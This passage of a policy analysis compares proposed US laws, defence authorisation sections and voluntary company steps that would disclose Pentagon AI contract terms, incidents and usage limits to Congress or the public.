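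These reports would go to the Pentagon. Banks told Vincent that the aim was to give the department "the visibility it needs to stop insider threats". Publishing the reports would defeat much of that purpose, because a list of the people who can reach a model's weights would help a spy decide whom to approach. Anyone could request the reports under FOIA, but the Pentagon could probably withhold most of their contents as classified or commercially confidential.

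This bill would give the Pentagon more information about the companies without telling outsiders much about what the Pentagon does with their models. Gillibrand told Vincent that the department was moving to deploy powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place", and reports about a company's security would address only part of that complaint.

The $100 million threshold could also leave companies out. The bill would cover all four companies with 2025 agreements if the threshold applies to each agreement's $200 million ceiling, but perhaps none of them if it applies only to the roughly $2 million that the Pentagon first committed to each. A developer that sells to the Pentagon through another company, as Anthropic first did through Palantir, might have no direct deal large enough to count.

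### Gillibrand's broader bill

Gillibrand had already introduced a more ambitious bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), in the U.S. Senate on 2 June 2026. It has no dollar threshold and covers companies that supply a "frontier" model under any kind of Pentagon agreement, which would include other transaction agreements. But the Secretary of Defense would decide which models count as frontier, so a Secretary who disliked the rules could designate very few.

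The bill would require an incident-reporting clause in new AI agreements, and the Pentagon would have 90 days to add the clause to existing ones. Companies would have the same deadlines as in the Banks–Gillibrand bill, 72 hours and seven days. The main difference is that the Secretary would then have seven days to notify the House and Senate armed services committees. The Pentagon would also have to protect trade secrets, classified information and details of vulnerabilities.

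The bill would also require the Pentagon to tell Congress about some uses of AI, as well as incidents. It creates a category of "high-consequence" applications, which includes autonomous weapons, support for lethal targeting, and cyber operations that affect outside systems. At least 15 days before first deploying a new type of high-consequence application, the Pentagon would have to describe its mission, safeguards and test results to the committees and identify the people accountable for it. In extraordinary circumstances, the Pentagon could wait until 48 hours after deployment. These notices would answer some of the questions about actual use that Senator Warren sent the Pentagon in July, though only for members of Congress.

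#### Limits written into law

The public would gain most from the bill's limits on use, because a statute is public even when a contract is secret. The bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI to select nuclear targets or launch nuclear weapons. With some exceptions, it would also bar the Pentagon from using AI to track a US person inside the country, map their contacts or build a dossier on them. It would ban most autonomous weapons but allow some systems that defend bases and ships under human supervision.

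Such limits would apply to every supplier. A new ban would also narrow the "any lawful use" terms that Google and xAI reportedly accepted, without anyone having to see or amend their agreements.

The bill's surveillance limits are stricter than OpenAI's published clauses in one respect, because they apply whether or not the surveillance is "intentional". But the bill exempts some counterintelligence and cybersecurity work. It forbids using AI to analyse commercially available data only if the "primary purpose" is to get around legal protections, and an official could often name another purpose as the primary one. It also uses FISA's definition of a US person, which leaves out most foreign students and visitors.

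If the Pentagon wanted an autonomous weapon that the exceptions did not cover, Congress would have to pass a joint resolution naming the system and its authorised missions. This is the bill's most unusual form of disclosure, and it could alert an enemy to a secret weapon. The bill reduces that risk by keeping the Pentagon's detailed justification in a classified annex, but the name and missions could still help an enemy.

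### The 2027 defence authorisation bill

New rules are most likely to come through the annual defence authorisation act, which sets policy for the Pentagon. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) reported that the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026. The Senate committee's version failed to reach the floor by a vote of 50 to 46, because that step normally needs 60 votes. Negotiators from the two chambers could still work from the committee's text.

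The bill was unfinished in early November, when industry groups were asking Congress to use it to renew a cybersecurity law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). In early December, lawmakers were still debating what to include in the bill, so it was unclear which of the following sections would stay in it.

#### Better public data on other transaction agreements

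Of the proposed rules, Section 817 of the Senate bill would do the most for public records. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes it as requiring the Pentagon to report other transaction agreements publicly in the same way as other contracts. The law already calls for a public database of these agreements, but the main database now requires an account.

If the records matched those for ordinary contracts, outsiders could look up the recipient, the money committed and the dates of modifications, but probably not the text of the agreement. For example, the records could show that OpenAI's agreement changed on 27 February 2026, but not that the change put its models on classified networks. Even that record might be missing if Congress kept the existing national security exception.

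#### A second route for the Banks–Gillibrand rules

The contents of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) also list Section 1634, "Insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large artificial intelligence contractors". The committee reported the bill in June, four months before Vincent's article. The section's title closely matches the subject of the Banks–Gillibrand bill. If the two texts are similar, the reporting rules could become law without a separate vote on that bill.

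Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, proposed a milder approach in an amendment to the House bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have the Pentagon issue guidance on insider threats that is expressly voluntary for companies. The Pentagon would then have to give the defence committees an unclassified report on the programme by July 2028. That report could become public more easily than companies' incident reports, but it would cover security risks and guidance, not contract terms.

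#### Reports of AI incidents

The House bill includes a programme to "report, track, analyze, and remediate" incidents and vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's AI systems, according to a summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The law firm Wiley explains in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) that an incident could include a system operating outside its approved guardrails. Soldiers, civilian staff and contractors' employees could make protected reports to an official chosen by the Secretary of Defense.

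Wiley warns that companies may be less willing to share unfinished models with the government if they have to report a wide range of vulnerabilities. The draft partly addresses this by protecting proprietary information and promising that a good-faith report would not, by itself, lead to action against a contract. Wiley considers that promise weaker than contractors might hope for, because a company could still lose a contract over the problem it reported if the Pentagon had other grounds.

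The programme would still be useful to outsiders if the Pentagon published totals, such as the number of incidents in which a system exceeded its guardrails. The Wiley alert mentions sharing lessons learned but doesn't describe any requirement to publish these totals.

#### Policies that contracts refer to

Some sections could change what existing contracts mean without revealing or amending them. The House subcommittee's draft would make the Pentagon update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, including the requirements for human involvement. OpenAI's published ban on directing autonomous weapons depends partly on this policy, so a stricter directive would tighten the ban and a looser one could weaken it. Outsiders could follow the change as long as the Pentagon kept publishing the directive.

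The Senate bill has its own section on human oversight of the use of force. According to Field, another Senate section would change the Pentagon's procurement rules to bar companies from training commercial models on government data. The standard data rule would then appear in a public regulation, though it might not cover other transaction agreements unless the parties adopted it.

The Senate bill also provides for an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials". A bill of materials lists a product's components, so this could give the Pentagon a clearer record of which AI model is in a system sold by Palantir or another integrator. The provision's title does not indicate that the public would see the list.

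Both chambers are also trying to reduce paperwork. By Field's count, the House bill would eliminate roughly 40 reporting requirements, and the Senate bill would repeal dozens of older provisions. Pentagon officials could fairly complain that new AI reports would undo some of this work, but the reports would at least cover a fast-growing activity that Congress has had trouble getting answers about.

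### Intelligence and spending bills

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists reports on "novel uses" of AI and a review of how intelligence agencies use AI to support targeting. Reports on intelligence work usually go to Congress and are often classified. They could help the intelligence committees check whether an agency's use of AI complies with the company's restrictions, but only if the committees also had the contract.

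Congress can also ask for information through the reports that accompany spending bills. These reports generally aren't legally binding, but agencies usually follow them because the same committees decide their budgets. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* announces "several new budget and reporting requirements" meant to get budget information to Congress faster. An AI agreement that reached its $200 million ceiling would be only about 0.02% of the roughly $1.07 trillion the committee recommends in total, so ordinary budget figures are a poor way to track one.

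The table lists the main conditions of the proposals that create a specific reporting duty. A dash means the summaries discussed above describe no such condition.

| Proposal | Sponsor | What it covers | Protection for sensitive information | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act | Banks and Gillibrand | Companies with Pentagon AI deals of $100 million or more | – | Proposed in October 2026 |
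| S. 4656 | Gillibrand | Frontier models designated by the Secretary of Defense | Classified, proprietary and vulnerability information | Sent to committee in June 2026 |
| Section 817 of the Senate defence bill | Senate Armed Services Committee | Other transaction agreements | – | In the committee's bill, which did not reach the Senate floor |
| House AI incident programme | House Armed Services subcommittee | AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with no dollar threshold | Classified, proprietary and other sensitive information | In the House defence bill |
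| Guidance on insider threats | Jackson | AI contractors with access to Pentagon systems or related technical information | Optional classified annex to the report | Offered as an amendment in June 2026 |

Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Proposals from advocacy groups

Groups outside government have mostly asked for limits on military AI or for general procurement reform. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), Allison McManus of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged Congress to use the defence bill to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. Such limits would be public if Congress put them in law, but they would not require the Pentagon to release the terms it had already agreed with a company.

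POGO submitted eight priorities for the defence bill, none of them specific to AI. They include limiting conflicts of interest and strengthening the Truth in Negotiations Act, which requires some contractors to give the government data on their costs. By September, POGO saw notable progress on six of the eight in at least one chamber's bill. More cost data could help an agency bargain with an AI company, but the data would go to the agency rather than the public. The act also does not generally cover other transaction agreements.

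Confidential reports from companies to the Pentagon would do little to reduce the industry influence that the Brennan Center criticises, because the companies and the Pentagon both have a stake in the arrangement's success. Reports to Congress would be a better check, and publishing the terms would also let independent researchers examine the arrangement.

### What shareholders and employees can demand

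At least five of the eight companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 announcement are publicly traded or have a publicly traded parent: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Oracle. Shareholders can propose that these companies report on how governments use their products. In 2019, Amazon's shareholders voted on two proposals about selling facial recognition to governments. About 27% of votes supported an independent study of the risks, while only about 2% supported restricting sales.

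In 2022 Microsoft's shareholders also rejected a request for a report on its development of military products. Such votes are usually advisory even when they pass, and the proposals typically let the company omit proprietary information. Google's two founders hold about half the votes at its parent company, so other shareholders have little chance of winning without them. A resolution could still get the board to explain publicly who approves military deals and what restrictions the company normally seeks.

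Employees have sometimes achieved more. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which then used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. They asked Google to leave the project and publish a policy against building warfare technology. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out weapons, but it dropped that pledge in February 2025. Google could do this by itself, whereas a restriction in a signed contract is harder to withdraw because the customer can see any change and may have to agree to it.

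Employees who knew a contract's terms could better judge whether they wanted to work on the project. Executives may object that employees should not decide which lawful work a company does for an elected government, but disclosure would not give them that decision.

### What companies could publish now

Companies could disclose more of their contract terms without waiting for Congress. OpenAI has already posted some clauses and could add the definitions those clauses rely on, the clause that gives it control of its safeguards, and a list of later modifications. Anthropic could publish the wording of the exceptions it grants to government customers. Google and xAI could confirm or correct the press reports about their contract terms.

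Some agreements may forbid the company to publish terms without the government's consent, and no company is allowed to publish classified terms. A company could reduce this problem by negotiating a publication clause at the start, with a deadline for both sides to agree on redactions. If an existing agreement prevents disclosure, the company could at least say so.

After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the only company publishing its contract terms may reasonably fear retaliation or losing the next deal to a competitor that discloses less. Several companies could reduce that risk by committing to publish the same list of terms. A common list would also make it harder for a company to publish only flattering clauses, because readers would notice what was missing.

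### Which terms would each proposal make public?

The table shows who would receive each kind of information. A dash means that the proposal does not appear to cover it.

| Contract term | Banks–Gillibrand | S. 4656 | Senate Section 817 | House incident programme | Companies, without a new law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price and obligated amount | – | – | Public | – | Could publish |
| Dates of modifications | – | – | Public | – | Could publish |
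| Usage restrictions | – | Limits in the law would be public; contract wording would not | – | – | Could publish unless classified |
| Model version | – | Congress, if an incident affects the model | – | – | Could publish at least the model family |
| Missions and responsible officials | – | Congress, for high-consequence uses | – | – | Could name the customer department |
| Safeguards | Pentagon | Congress, for high-consequence uses | – | – | Could describe them without giving settings |
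| Incidents | Pentagon | Pentagon, then Congress | – | Pentagon | Could publish a summary after fixing the problem |
| Termination rights | – | – | – | – | Could publish |

Congress could fill the largest gap by adding usage restrictions and termination rights to the information that Section 817 would make public. The extra work would mainly be redaction, because both sides have already written these terms by the time they sign. The Pentagon might object that other transaction agreements are meant to be quick and to attract companies that avoid ordinary government contracts, but a publication delay like the UK's 90 days would let it start using a model before it had finished deciding what to withhold.
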